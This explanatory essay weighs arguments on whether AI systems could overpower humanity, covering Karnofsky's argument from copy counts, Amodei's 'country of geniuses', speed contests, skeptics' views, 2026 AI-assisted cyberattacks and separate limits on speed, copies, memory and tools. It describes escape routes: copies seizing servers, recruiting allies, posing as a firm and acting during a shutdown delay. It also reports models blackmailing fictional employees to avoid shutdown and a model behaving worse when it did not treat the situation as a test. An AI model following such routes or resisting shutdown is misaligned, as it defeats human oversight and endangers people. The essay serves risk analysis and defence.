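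Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this distinction in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He begins with the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought a vastly more intelligent system might have, such as hacking, manipulating people and developing weapons. An assembled system would probably have lesser versions of them, and for some purposes those might be enough:

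| Activity | What expert skill, numbers and speed could do | What might need better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Search huge amounts of software for familiar kinds of flaw | Break codes that experts consider sound, though the attack on HAWK may have needed only persistence |
| Making money | Do skilled remote work in any quantity | Consistently beat other well-equipped traders |
| Manipulating people | Give every target a patient, well-informed con artist | Persuade almost anyone to do almost anything |
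| Developing weapons | Help people make known weapons | Invent entirely new kinds |
| Strategy | Revise plans constantly as news arrives | Foresee what opponents will do years ahead |
| Improving AI | Run and analyse many experiments | Find methods that no human researcher would |

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky thinks AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity without any superpowers. His argument has five premises:

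1. The AI can do any intellectual work that a person can do remotely from a computer.
2. Training it takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ per second to run one copy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the model could therefore run 300 million copies for a year.
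3. The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Their number could reach billions.
4. Some copies get control of computers that people can't easily shut down. They might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or fake normal work on a company's own machines.
5. The copies work together against people.

Humanity would then face an opponent with human skills and a population comparable to humanity's, which Karnofsky calls a "civilization-level problem". He compares it to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He discussed the subject again a year later in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

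The number of copies is very uncertain. If training took a tenth of the computing power that Karnofsky assumes and each copy took ten times as much to run, the total would fall to 3 million, which is still more than the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Existing chips could run many more copies, at least of a mid-sized model, but those chips belong to many different owners.

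If the copies ran 50 times faster, there would be enough computing power for at most 6 million of them. They would have an advantage in exchanges where the quicker side wins, but they could be in fewer places at once.

The fourth premise is harder to satisfy on a large scale. If a rack runs 870 copies, which is Epoch AI's figure, and draws roughly 120 kilowatts, a million copies would need about 140 megawatts. That is as much power as a large data centre uses, and the authorities could cut it off. Ten thousand copies would need only a dozen racks, which someone could rent without attracting much attention. A hidden group of 10,000 experts could do serious harm, but it could not outnumber humanity.

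Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. Borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, he describes the unused computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped copy could break into a few servers, duplicate itself and recruit people to rent more, all while passing as an ordinary trading firm.

The essay assumes the fifth premise, that the copies would work together against people. Some people expect AIs from different companies to keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that they would not if they had more in common with each other than with people and were willing to cooperate. Amodei adds that AI companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways.

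Current agents often cooperate badly on shared code. A thousand of them were able to work together on a formal proof, but they could use a proof checker to find out which results to trust. Agents planning a rebellion would have no equivalent check, so an agent invited to join could not easily tell whether the invitation came from an ally or from a developer testing its loyalty.

### Amodei's hostile "country of geniuses"

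In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares powerful AI to a new country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He asks what a national security adviser should make of such a country, and thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. AI's lack of a body might not prevent this, since it could hire people, who already do plenty of work for employers they have never met.

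Part of this argument depends on superhuman intelligence. If one nation's army controlled the geniuses, Amodei expects they would outsmart other countries as thoroughly as people would outsmart mice in a war. Human-level reasoners would lack this advantage because the best human strategists would judge each decision equally well. The AI country's main strengths would then be its 50 million workers and tenfold speed advantage, and the argument would be close to Karnofsky's.

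Whether the country would turn hostile depends on its goals and character, which don't have to be superhuman either. Amodei thinks training doesn't guarantee obedience. In laboratory tests, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and other companies' models often did the same. But he also doesn't think training must produce an AI that seeks power. Models learn many humanlike characters from their training text, and he thinks people who predict models' behaviour from first principles are too confident.

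An obedient system could also be dangerous if the wrong people gave it orders. Amodei is most worried about biological weapons. Few people have the skill to make one, and those who do usually have careers and a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and discipline. An AI that patiently guided such a person through the work and corrected their mistakes would give an expert's ability to someone who lacks an expert's reasons for restraint. The AI would only need to be about as good as a human specialist to do this.

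Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei thinks the best objection is that few violent people would want to use such a weapon or have the patience for months of work, but he thinks this protection is too weak to rely on.

Mirror life is another biological danger, though creating it might require deeper insight. It would consist of organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Other organisms might be unable to break them down, and they could then spread without limit. Amodei suggests that an AI far more capable than today's might discover how to make them sooner than human scientists would.

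Dictatorship, by contrast, may mainly require a large number of workers. Amodei points out that a dictator depends on people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse. Suppose a government wanted to read transcripts of everything 100 million people said. If each person spoke for 100 minutes a day at 150 words a minute, they would produce 1.5 trillion words a day. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day could read 120,000 words, so the government would need 12.5 million readers.

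The transcripts come to about 23 million tokens per second. That is less than 5% of what the newest Nvidia chips could write at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, and reading takes less computing power than writing. Most people could spot open criticism of the government in a transcript, so this kind of surveillance doesn't require special insight.

### When the faster side wins

Some contests depend on speed. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern argues that a controller's speed, its intelligence and the precision of its equipment can partly replace one another. For example, a robot hand with a high-speed camera can always win at rock-paper-scissors. It sees which shape a person's hand is starting to form and makes the shape that beats it. The robot doesn't need to understand psychology because it effectively moves second.

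In financial markets, a trader who is a nanosecond faster may get most of the profitable trades. DeepMind's AlphaStar controlled its units in the strategy game StarCraft so quickly and precisely that researchers slowed it down to make the contest more interesting. A virus has no intelligence, yet it can reproduce too fast for its victims to respond.

Speed matters so much in these cases because the faster side can react to an opponent's move before it takes effect, or because the first to act wins. It matters less in a contest to develop a new weapon, where both sides have to wait for experiments. Gwern also warns that giving up intelligence for speed can be a mistake at the extremes, since a slightly smarter robot can make up for a lot of lost speed.

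Emergency shutdown is a contest of this kind. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the 750 tokens per second that GPT-5.6 Sol can reach in Ultrafast mode, a model could write

35 × 750 ≈ 26,000 tokens

in that time, or about 40 pages of text. If someone took five minutes to notice the problem before giving the order, the model could write another 225,000 tokens.

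Token counts overstate how much the model could do, because it also has to wait for other computers. Suppose each action takes 150 tokens to write and half a second to carry out. At 750 tokens per second, the model could complete 50 actions in 35 seconds. At the standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, it could complete 10 in the same time. Fifty actions would be enough to copy files or change passwords, but probably not to build anything in the physical world.

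### Defenders with AI of their own

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think arguments like Karnofsky's and Amodei's confuse intelligence with power. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power as the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Krakauer, they think people became more powerful through better technology rather than better brains, and they see AI as more technology for people to use.

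On this view, even a very capable AI becomes dangerous only if it acquires power, and organisations have good reasons not to hand power over. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

A system that behaved well until it had power would be harder to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings. Amodei gives an example that partly supports them. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it no longer treated the situation as a test, it behaved worse. Looking inside the model exposed a problem that an ordinary test might have missed, but only because the researchers knew what to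 look for.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that human slowness rarely matters. Where it does, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and leave people in overall control. This works well for a reactor, but a fast attacker would search for gaps in the controls, so Gwern's contests are a more serious exception than the reactor.

They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They are unimpressed by a test in which participants who were persuaded lost at most a £20 bonus, because it shows little about whether an AI could persuade a guard to unlock a door.

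An AI that is weak at persuasion could partly make up for it by approaching many people. If one person in 10,000 would help a hostile AI, it could recruit 100 allies by approaching a million people, but the other 999,900 might report it.

Defenders can also use AI, for example to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. A model asked for a persuasive email can't determine whether the email will be used for advertising or fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor favour strengthening email filters and other defences at the point of attack. But they explicitly leave out military AI, so their argument does not address Amodei's worry about armies of autonomous drones.

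### Long plans in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking, but doubt that it would gain a large advantage in long-range strategy. Unlike a bridge design, which can be judged before construction, a strategy for a country can't be judged until people have followed it for years. Small, unpredictable events accumulate during those years, so further analysis becomes less and less useful.

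Barak and Edelman also think that people facing a hostile AI would have plenty of help from other AI systems. Their thought experiment compares two companies, one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers and the other staffed and run entirely by AI. They think the AI engineers would be extremely valuable but the AI chief executive would have little advantage over the human one.

Barak and Edelman take some of their evidence from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, yet the executives earned three times as much. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies choose leaders for many other qualities and nobody in the Swedish data could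 think 50 times faster than the rest.

A reader objected that scientists also depend on long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, and nobody knew whether it would work until Grigori Perelman completed it. Another reader pointed out that a hostile AI would need only one long plan that people could not match.

Chaos may also favour a fast system, because a planner who can respond quickly doesn't have to see as far ahead. Suppose an error in a plan doubles every day. It would grow about a thousandfold between the meetings of a committee that met every ten days, but would only double between the corrections of a system that revised the plan daily. Speed helps only if new information arrives daily and corrections take effect quickly, which is more often true of a cyberattack than of a drug trial.

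People with AI assistants could react quickly too, but only if they let the assistants act without waiting for approval. The human chief executive in the thought experiment might therefore have to choose between falling behind and giving up some control.

AI could help cause some disasters without doing much strategic planning. A terrorist, for example, could supply the long-term goal and use AI only for short technical jobs, where Barak and Edelman expect it to be strongest. They agree that people will misuse AI, but their argument is about AI escaping human control.

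### What the cyberattacks of 2026 suggest

Computer security offers some early evidence, because both attackers and defenders use AI. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most of them got in by basic means that don't require superhuman reasoning, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials.

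In September, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker can try something and move on if it fails, but a hospital can't let an AI experiment with the systems its patients depend on.

Software companies were already issuing fixes at record rates, but experts had not seen a similar rise in attacks. Early in November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne thought AI had made old flaws much easier to find and exploit on a large scale, but had not created new ways to attack.

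Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers had combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel" (*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin, 2026).

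This is good evidence that speed and numbers can do harm without better reasoning. NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not change their goals much. But the threat may already be changing. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the leading models had changed the risks for every organisation.

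Defenders have found software flaws easier to discover than to fix. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4% of these were marked as fixed. Some of the others may have been recent reports, minor problems or flaws that maintainers had fixed without updating the ledger.

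Finding a software flaw consists mostly of reading code and running programs, which AI can do quickly. Maintainers then have to confirm the flaw, write a repair and test it, and users have to install the new version. If an AI finds 100 flaws a week and maintainers can fix 40, the backlog grows by 60 a week. If the AI finds 1,000 and nothing else changes, the backlog grows by 960 a week. AI can help write and test repairs, but it can't make every user install them.

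Narayanan and Kapoor were right that AI would help defenders find flaws in their own systems, but defenders are safer only once they fix those flaws. Amodei is more hopeful about computer security than about biology, where he thinks attackers have a greater advantage. Slow laboratory work would delay an attacker, but once released, a contagious disease spreads by itself, while governments have to work through slow institutions to detect it and vaccinate millions of people.

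### Limiting the parts separately

Nobody knows how to measure a model's depth of insight precisely or turn it down by half. The other parts of an assembled system are easier to measure, and an operator can limit each one separately:

| Part | What to measure | Possible limit | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tokens per second in a single chain of thought | A maximum speed for systems that can act on the outside world | Slower work, including slower responses to attacks |
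| Copies | Chips in use and copies running | A maximum for each job or customer | Fewer attempts and less work at once |
| Memory | What the harness saves and which copies can read it | Separate notes for each copy, deleted after the job | Copies repeat mistakes and relearn the same lessons |
| Tools | Accounts, networks and machines the system can reach | Access only to what the job requires | More interruptions and some jobs left undone |

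Limiting one part of the system may fail if the operator ignores the others. Fourteen copies running at 54 tokens per second write about as much as one copy at 750. If a task is easy to divide among copies, a speed limit therefore achieves little without a limit on the number of copies. When the outcome depends on reaction time, however, all 14 slow copies might respond too late.

Automatic controls can reduce the need for a low speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a set threshold. A breaker that took a tenth of a second to act would let a model writing 750 tokens per second produce only 75 more. But the breaker would have to recognise the dangerous action, and people would soon switch it off if it stopped too many harmless jobs.

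Deleting a system's notes would currently reduce its performance fairly little, since the best system in *Continual Learning Bench* got only about a quarter of the possible benefit from experience. The loss will grow as systems get better at learning from experience. Deleting notes also can't remove dangerous knowledge that a model acquired in training, because that knowledge is stored in the weights.

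Limiting an AI's tools can work even when the AI knows how to do something harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a principle from computer security called least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. Suppliers outside the AI industry can also help. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Better screening would block such an order whether a person or an AI placed it.

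The operator's limits don't apply to anyone who runs a copy of the model on their own hardware. Some of the autumn's attackers used open models, which anyone can download. The remaining limits on such users are on chips and on access to outside systems. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and wants the United States to stop selling them to the Chinese government. Companies that rent out chips could also check what large customers are running, though they would be much more likely to miss a dozen racks than a whole data centre.

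Every limit on AI agents gives an advantage to competitors who don't impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if people have to approve every action, they will either approve without looking or lose business to a less careful rival. Operators can reduce this disadvantage by setting strict limits only where mistakes could be serious and permanent. A thousand agents proving theorems on computers with no outside connection could run at full speed. An agent that orders DNA could wait for a person to approve each purchase, which would add a few minutes to a delivery that takes days.
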